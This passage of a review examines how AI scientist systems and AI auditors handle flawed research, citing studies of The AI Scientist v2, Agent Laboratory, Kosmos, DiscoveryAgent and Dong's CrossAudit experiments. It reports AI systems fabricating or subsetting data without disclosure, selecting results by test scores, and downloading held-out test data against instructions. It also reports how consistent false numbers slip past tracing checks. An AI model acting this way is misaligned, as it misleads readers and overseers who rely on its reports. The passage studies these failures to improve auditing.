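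*Using test data in training.* Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so that even a program that knew the rule could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the answers. Neither system looked at them in its 20 runs, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the limit in five of its runs, including three of 100%. In those five runs it had used only part of the data or had made up a new dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. According to Undark (2026), some of the papers seemed to state that the analysis used the original data.

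How far a score exceeds the limit helps to show whether it came from testing on a subset or from made-up data. Agent Laboratory once reported 71% where the limit was 70%, after testing on a subset. On a random subset of 1,000 items, chance gives a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, so 71% is unremarkable. A score of 100% almost certainly means that the test data had no flipped labels. Luo and colleagues could see this because they had flipped the labels themselves, but an ordinary reader would see only an excellent result. Rerunning the script would create the made-up dataset again and give the same score.

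*Beyond Execution* (2026) also reports undisclosed changes of this kind. It describes 30 tasks in which AI systems had to reproduce research. The most common failures were incomplete execution (53.3%) and undisclosed changes to the experimental protocol (20.0%), and checking that the program finished normally does not detect either one.

To test for misuse of metrics, the team let the systems report two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. The team then added errors to the test data that lowered one measure more than the other, which gave the systems a reason to report only the higher one. The systems did not choose measures on that basis. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was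 the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of its 40 runs. These choices were careless, but they don't look like attempts to flatter the results.

*Reporting the best test result.* Researchers normally use validation data to choose between models and use the test data only once, at the end. In both systems, the automatic scoring step that decides which experiments to continue or report has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and had each system choose ten times per project. If a system did not use the test scores, reversing them would not change its choices.

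| Candidate the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflated the results in any actual paper, because the team altered the scores by hand. As in the example with 20 seeds, the inflation depends on how many candidates a system tries and how much their scores vary by chance.

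### Detections and false alarms

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could find the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Where a fault was rare or absent, as with the use of test data in training, they put it into existing projects by hand and changed the logs to match. They told the auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, how to recognise the fault being tested. It examined each project once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code.

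| Fault | Paper alone: found | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: found | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. It suspected the use of test data more often in sound projects than in faulty ones. Adding logs and code raised its accuracy to 74.0%. They doubled the detection rate for selection by test result, with almost no change in false alarms. This is to be expected from the 20 seeds, because the evidence of selection is in the discarded runs.

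An auditor with these rates would still be a poor basis for rejecting papers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers selected by test result. The auditor would flag 67 of them and 243 (27%) of the other 900, so only about one flag in five would be right. The real auditor was also looking for a known fault, and nobody had tried to hide anything from it. If a system logs only its final run, the log is no more useful to an auditor than the script. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require complete logs and code with AI-generated papers, which seems sensible, but journals would also need a way to check that a log is complete.

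### Judging Kosmos statement by statement

An audit can also start from the finished report and check its statements. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI scientist system from the company Edison Scientific that receives a dataset and a broad research objective and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in its reports cites either a paper or a notebook, a file that contains code and its output.

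The team took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts found 79.4% of them accurate, which implies 81 statements.

| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The figure for interpretation is based on 19 statements, so its 95% interval is about 36% to 77%. Edison's staff chose the three reports and call them representative.

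A data-analysis statement describes the output of a program, so anyone with the notebook and the data can rerun the program. The experts had the harder task of writing their own analysis without seeing Kosmos's code, much as in an independent rebuild, though the numbers did not have to match exactly. One statement described a very strong negative correlation, in mice kept warm, between a type of membrane fat and a compound called carnosine. The expert found only a weak correlation that was not significant, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice, an error that rerunning the notebook would presumably have repeated.

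Rerunning code can't check an interpretation, because no program outputs one. The experts had to judge whether the conclusion followed from the results, assuming the results were correct and doing no analysis of their own. In one case, the membrane fat made up 0.3100 of the total in cooled mice, 0.2999 in mice kept warm and 0.3063 in untreated mice. Kosmos concluded that cooling changes the make-up of membranes in a way that could help preserve their function. A rerun could confirm all three figures, but the expert rejected the conclusion, partly because the untreated mice fell between the other two groups and partly because the difference might be too small to matter to a membrane.

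Kosmos reports contain three or four narratives of about 25 claims each. If 79.4% of claims are accurate, each report would contain roughly 15 to 20 wrong ones on average, with nothing to mark them. The evaluation did not test whether Kosmos had chosen sensible analyses.

For two of its discoveries, the Edison team asked its data-analysis agent to test a claim five times on the original data, and all five attempts agreed. This agreement is limited evidence because the attempts used the same agent, the same data and a prompt that contained the claim, so they could easily share a mistake. The team's checks on other groups' data are better evidence. For a finding about ageing brain cells in mice, data from another laboratory showed the same pattern, though with more modest changes.

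### Mismatches between papers and their code

Some errors are mismatches between a paper's description of a method and the code meant to implement it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests how well AI models find them. It includes 92 real mismatches from 72 papers, mostly in AI. Users had reported 42 of them on GitHub, and the other 50 came from published attempts to reproduce earlier work. To cover more fields, the researchers had GPT-5 alter the code of other projects, which added 543 artificial mismatches.

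One paper describes adjusting a network's values with two numbers calculated from the network's settings. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, which the paper does not mention. If the paper's results came from this code, a rerun would match them even though the paper describes a different method.

Each of 22 models received a paper with its code and had to list the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped check the list of real mismatches beforehand, so confirming a mismatch that someone else has described seems much easier than finding it. The models did worst when the code did something important that the paper left out. A model can use the paper's claims to decide what to check in the code, but it has no similar guide to which of a program's thousands of lines the paper should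 have mentioned.

Few of the mismatches that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were false alarms. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the output of three models on 20 papers and pooled the genuine mismatches, 129 in total. GPT-5 found 66 of them and raised 9 false alarms, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 53 with 3 false alarms, and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B found 72 with 31. A mismatch reported by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore worth following up, but all three models missed more than 40% of the pooled mismatches, so an empty report is weak evidence that a paper has none.

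SciCoQA leaves out ordinary bugs because they are unrelated to how the paper describes the method. It would not cover the 20 seeds either, since the code there does what the paper describes.

A newer model did better on the same 92 mismatches. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Dude* that a single agent running GPT-5.4 found 58.7% of them, and that 91.5% of its reports were correct. When several agents divided the work, some starting from the paper and others from the code, they found 75.0%, but only 74.2% of their reports were correct. These percentages imply that the single agent found 54 mismatches and raised 5 false alarms, while the group found 69 and raised 24. Liu and colleagues used a different AI model from SciCoQA's to decide which reports matched, so part of the gain over 46.7% may come from the scoring.

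### Newer systems

Later work also finds that AI-written papers look better than the code and results behind them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a test called ResearchArena in which coding agents carried out whole research projects. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviews that also considered the code and results showed that these scores were too high.

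In a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and 21 of the 135 submissions passed an AI judge's integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the judgments and found that most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work, while outright cheating was rare. They also traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A second AI judge passed twice as many of the 30 submissions it examined as the first did, so the pass rate depends on the judge.

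The XCIENTIST system is designed to prevent such mismatches by requiring specific evidence for each claim. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 3.6% and 16.7% of the system's claims did not match their sources, code or experiments, depending on the task and the type of evidence. Three comparison systems had higher rates in every case. XCIENTIST's developers did the audit themselves, so an outside check would be useful.

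How a system organises its log also affects what an auditor can find. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI scientist system that saves every step in a fixed structure. They took 50 claims from its final report on classifying stars, falsified 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They did the same for Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent. They scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of false claims it found with the share of its flags that were correct.

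The best auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with DiscoveryAgent's full record but 0.268 with the report alone, roughly what it would get by flagging nine of the 50 claims at random. Its score with the full record was lower for the other two systems, although their records also contained the evidence. In one case the Kosmos report gave the coverage of some measurements as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary file just pointed to another file with the right number. For the coding agent, the team had deleted a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the deletion. The warning concerned selection, the problem in the example with 20 seeds.

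These scores mainly measure whether an auditor can find a disagreement between a report and its record. If the record is wrong and the report matches it, there is no disagreement to find. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) found that checks that trace each number to a file have the same limit.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper written from one of the system's runs. Four had the paper and the code and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the saved records and an AI auditor to question, and found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were tiny, and the experiment doesn't show whether the records or the auditor accounted for the difference.

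One audit uncovered a fault that nobody had planted. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the held-out test data, despite instructions not to. The auditor traced the download to a particular round. Queen and colleagues restored the state saved at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. They also excluded Kosmos from the comparison on this task because it had fetched the benchmark's answers from the internet.

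## An experiment with planted errors in AI-written results

The audits in the last section mostly used AI models as auditors, so they don't show how an AI auditor compares with a rerun or with ordinary software. Comparing them requires planting known errors and running every check on the same material. Dong, an independent researcher, did this in November 2026 in three studies of CrossAudit, a system in which an AI model from one company reads work by a model from another and ordinary software checks whatever it can. Dong preregistered the studies, fixing the hypotheses and stopping rules in writing before the first AI call.

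Two of the studies use SciCode, a benchmark that splits research problems from 16 scientific subfields into steps. Scientists wrote numerical tests for each step. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote three programs for each step, and a program counted as correct if it passed the tests.

### A false number in one file or in all of them

For the results study, Dong took 74 correct programs that each output at most ten numbers. Dong packaged each one with its inputs, a script that runs it and writes a log, a results file that cites a log line for each value, and a one-paragraph report. Dong then copied each package and planted a false value in the copy.

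In 49 copies, the files were inconsistent. For example, a report might have two digits swapped while the log still had the right number. In the other 25, the same false number appeared in the log, the results file and the report. An AI agent that invented a result and wrote a matching log would produce a package like this.

CrossAudit's software traces each number in the report to its source. Every number comes with a file name and the exact text it was taken from, and the software opens the file and compares that text with the file's contents. The next table shows how tracing and rerunning work on a hypothetical program whose right answer is 1.

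| Package | Program prints | Log | Report | Tracing | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Slip in the report | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | Flags it | Flags it |
| Same false number in every file | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Passes | Flags it |
| Wrong program | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Passes | Passes |

Dong's packages covered the first three rows. Tracing flagged all 49 packages whose files disagreed and none of the 25 with a consistent false number. A rerun flagged 70 of the 74. Dong doesn't report which group the four misses came from, but the rerun must have found at least 21 of the 25 errors that tracing missed. It found them because the program printed a different value from the one in the files.

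The AI reader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read each package four times and flagged 23 of the 25. It usually worked out the result from the code and inputs. In one case it calculated a KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and got 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on wrong calculations, so 21 identified the actual error. The study can't show how well the AI reader would have done on the other 49 packages, because the reader's instructions included the results of the tracing.

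The AI reader also flagged 12 of the 74 packages without a planted error. An AI model later reviewed these flags and judged eight of them right, because the packages contained unintended mistakes. Several reports, for instance, stated that the program had run "on the inputs in inputs.py" when the inputs were in the test command. The other four flags were wrong, including one for a syntax error that didn't exist. Tracing and rerunning passed all 74 of these packages, but Dong had required that in advance.

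### Rerunning a wrong program

All 74 programs were correct, so every planted error was a mismatch between a program's output and the reported results, which is the only kind of error rerunning can find. The 70 out of 74 therefore measures how well rerunning detects such mismatches, not how often it would expose a wrong result in general. Dong also had 81 programs that failed SciCode's tests, but did not build results packages from them. A package containing one of those programs, with its output faithfully copied into the log and the report, would have been an example of the last row of the table.

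That case appears in *Intervention anchors and scientific verification in synthetic vascular predictive representations* (You, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly cardiologists in Shanghai, wrote a simple mathematical model whose right answers they could calculate separately. The model's state is three numbers, which it multiplies at each step by fixed factors of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.93 before adding the effect of an action. If the state is (1, 1, 1) and the action adds 1 to the first number, the right answer is (1.65, 0.80, 0.93). A program that ignores the action gives (0.65, 0.80, 0.93).

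The team made nine faulty versions of the program, including one that left out the action, and ran each with 64 seeds. All 576 runs finished normally, but each failed at least one comparison with a known answer or with the program's stated scope. All 320 runs of valid versions passed. When the team reran a faulty program, the result matched the first run exactly. You and colleagues point out that this had to happen because the program was deterministic. Their example is useful because the same faulty program passes the rerun check but fails the comparisons.

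### How close counts as a match

The rerun in Dong's study missed four errors because of the rule it used to compare numbers. This was the default rule in NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python. It treats a and b as equal if

|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |b|

The second term is strict, allowing a relative difference of only 0.001%. If a program prints 1 and the report gives 1.05, the difference is thousands of times larger than the rule allows. The first term is an absolute allowance, which is far too generous for very small numbers. The charge of an electron is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, but a report that gave it as 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, a thousand times too large, would pass because the difference is much smaller than 10⁻⁸. NumPy's documentation warns about this and notes that the rule treats 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ as close.

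All four missed errors were changes to outputs near zero. Two of those outputs were "floating-point zeros", presumably rounding error where the exact answer is zero, and multiplying such a value by 1,000 hardly matters. Removing the absolute allowance would catch the other two errors, but a purely relative rule would also report a large mismatch if one computer returned 10⁻¹⁷ for a quantity that is exactly zero and another returned −3 × 10⁻¹⁷. It is better to choose the absolute allowance for each quantity, or to use units in which typical values are around 1.

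Other projects allow much larger differences. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had an AI agent rebuild the analyses of 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. They counted a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine learning papers, uses the same 5% tolerance when a paper doesn't give its own. Two of Dong's seven kinds of planted error changed a number by 5%. If the right value is 100 and the paper prints 105, the rerun's 100 is only 4.8% below the printed value, so it counts as a match.

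In the cancer study, the agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims, and widening the tolerance from 5% to 10% added only 3.5 percentage points. But even a 5% tolerance can hide a reversal when the claim is a comparison. For example, a paper might report a cancer rate of 100 per million in men and 104 in women, and a rerun might give 103 and 101. Both numbers match within 5%, but the paper's claim that the rate is higher in women has failed to reproduce.

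Under the *Artifact Badges* rules of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, a paper can earn a badge for validated results only if the new results agree with the paper's "to a tolerance deemed acceptable for experiments of the given type" and the differences don't change its main claims. The reversal would fail the second condition.

Some programs return slightly different results each time they run, so the tolerance must also allow for chance. *Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026) measures this variation before setting a tolerance. Docking programs estimate how strongly a drug candidate binds to a protein. Scores typically varied by 0.04 kilocalories per mole between seeds, and by 0.18 or 0.43 between computers, depending on the software versions. The tolerance was 2.0, well above these, so ordinary variation should rarely cause a mismatch. But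 if the scores are read as binding energies at room temperature, a difference of 2.0 means a roughly thirtyfold difference in binding strength. The measured variation shows how small a tolerance can reasonably be, but how large it can be depends on what the paper claims.

Sometimes no tolerance reliably separates correct measurements from faulty ones. You et al. give formulas for a measurement with random noise and a fault that reverses its sign. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001 and the true value is 0.001, a 5% tolerance rejects about 62% of correct measurements. A fixed tolerance of 0.0005 rejects almost none of them and still catches the reversed sign. But if the true value is only 0.0001, the same fixed tolerance misses the reversed sign more than 99% of the time. The signal is then no larger than the noise, so a single measurement can't show whether the program is right.

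### Reading wrong programs

In the code study, the AI reader read each of the 81 defective programs and 150 correct ones eight times. It saw the code and the description of each step but none of the tests. One serious objection in any reading was enough to flag a program.

At first the reader's instructions opened with the whole research problem. The reader flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program for one step did not solve the entire problem. Dong then rewrote the instructions to name the step as the task and reran the study on the same programs. The reader now flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Judged by detection rate alone, the new instructions made the reader worse.

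The earlier calculation with an invented reader shows what these rates are worth. The reader gave a result a 0.6 probability of being right. If the AI reader doesn't flag the program,

P(right | no flag) = (0.640 × 0.6) / (0.640 × 0.6 + 0.272 × 0.4) = 0.384 / 0.493 ≈ 0.78.

If it does flag the program, the probability falls to about 0.43. Either answer is informative but not decisive. Rerunning the same programs would leave the probability at 0.6.

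Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the programs, also read them for defects. Its detection rate for defective programs was 46.9 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's. Part of the gap may reflect a difference in the two models' general ability, not a particular difficulty Haiku has in seeing its own mistakes.

The labels "correct" and "defective" are imperfect. Dong cites an expert audit of SciCode that found contradictory descriptions and tests with tolerances so tight that they rejected correct solutions, so some of the 81 defective programs may be fine. Some programs labelled correct may also be defective, since a program can reach the right number using the wrong method. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, had AI models write simulations of electricity grids and compared each answer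 with that of a reference program. They then reviewed programs whose answers had matched. When the models had received selected documentation and targeted repairs, the reviewers confirmed that 88% of these programs had carried out the requested analysis, compared with only 66% with plain repair.

### Faulty data

The data study concerns the input data, which a rerun does not check. Dong drew samples of 120 rows from four public tables, which cover concrete strength, aircraft wing noise, power plant output and the temperatures at which materials become superconductors. Each sample came with a card that explained the columns and their units. Of the 280 samples, 140 were clean and the other 140 each had one of seven faults, with 20 samples per fault.

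One fault put −999 in some cells as if it were a measurement, much like the 99 in the four ages. Before building any samples, Dong wrote a rule-based check from the cards to find impossible negative values, values outside the stated range, codes such as −999, duplicate rows and suspiciously round numbers.

| | Faulty samples flagged (of 140) | Clean samples flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 92 | 0 |
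| AI reader | 65 | 4 |
| Either one | 112 | 4 |

The rule-based check found every fault it had a rule for, and these faults account for 80 of its 92 flags. The AI reader was worse on those faults and missed all 20 samples with duplicate rows. It did better on faults that require understanding what the columns mean. In one sample, the radii of three atoms differed by 135 picometres, but their average radius was listed as 1.6 picometres. The reader flagged this as impossible. Dong had converted the average to ångströms, a unit 100 times larger, without changing the label.

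Neither check found any of the 20 samples in which Dong had shuffled the outcome column among 30% of the rows. In the concrete data, for example, some mixtures would be listed with another mixture's strength. Every value remains plausible, and the column's average and range stay the same, but its relation to the other columns weakens. If an ingredient's true correlation with strength is 0.8, the shuffled file would give about 0.56, because 30% of the pairs are now random. A rerun would return 0.56 every time. To find the fault, someone would have to compare the file with the original measurements or notice that about a third of the rows fit the overall pattern badly.

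### The limits of the three studies

The experiments are small, with at most ten output numbers per package and data samples of 120 rows, and all the programs came from one AI model. Dong planted the errors in the results and data studies, and errors that arise naturally may be harder to find. The AI reader caught consistent false numbers by doing short calculations by hand, which it couldn't do for an experiment that takes a week on a cluster.

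The study is itself AI-written research. Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and no human rated anything. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reviewed each report with access to the raw records. According to Dong, it was reliable at recalculating figures but unreliable at judging what they meant.

In a related study by Dong, an AI reader examined the wrong program in 384 readings. The automatic checks missed the mistake because they tested whether the code was the same in every condition, and every condition used the same wrong program. Claude noticed the problem only while reading a rating sheet, when it saw that a program had given correct answers where it was supposed to give wrong ones.

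A single command regenerates Dong's figures and main table from stored records and confirms that they are identical to the published ones. This check can't show that the records are right, and it would also have passed a figure based on those 384 readings.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Dong's software traces numbers. A broader proposal is to link every claim in an AI-written paper to its evidence, as XCIENTIST, the AI scientist system built by Wang and colleagues, does. They distinguish three links:

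- *From source to idea:* does the cited paper support what the system attributes to it?
- *From idea to code:* is the method in the paper the one that ran?
- *From experiment to claim:* do the completed experiments support the conclusion as worded?

Similar schemes differ mainly in what they record. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes giving each claim its own record, so that a reviewer can search for claims that the evidence contradicts. Its example is a paper that reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points when the log shows a smaller one. *Paper Pilot* (2026) would link every number to the version of the code, the seed, the logs and a digital fingerprint of the data. The fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the file since the experiment, but it does not reveal errors that were already in the file, such as the 99.

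Links like these do make a paper easier to check. Wang and colleagues examined 362 links in XCIENTIST's work and found three confirmed mismatches and 26 cases where the records were too thin to tell. Three comparison systems left 172 of 344 cases undecided. When an AI model with web access later looked for more evidence on all 198 undecided cases, 135 were supported, 35 were mismatches and 28 stayed open. Missing records therefore did not reliably indicate a false claim, but checking those claims took an extra search.

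The checks on the second link, from idea to code, go further than Dong's tracing because they require evidence that the described method ran. The checks on numbers are weaker because Wang and colleagues recalculated the numbers from stored results. A false value written consistently into every file would presumably pass, as it did with Dong's software.

Some of XCIENTIST's own claims had intact links to evidence that gave them little support. In one case, the system attributed two findings to an earlier paper, but the auditors could trace the wording only to the system's own summary of that paper. In another, it claimed that a technique made training more stable, but the linked results contained only final errors and loss histories, with no measure of stability. In a third, it called one component of a model essential because the model did badly without it. But the experiment had skipped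 the component's training and left its random, untrained output in the final answer, which could have caused the bad results.

The auditors caught all three because they compared the wording of the claim with what the evidence could show. Software that checks only whether a link exists would have passed them. Counting mismatches also gives trivial and serious ones equal weight. For example, one of XCIENTIST's confirmed mismatches was a range printed as 1.06–1.75% that should have been 1.05–1.76%.

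Kosmos's reports have the same weakness. Every statement in them cites a notebook or a paper, but experts rejected about two in five of the interpretations.
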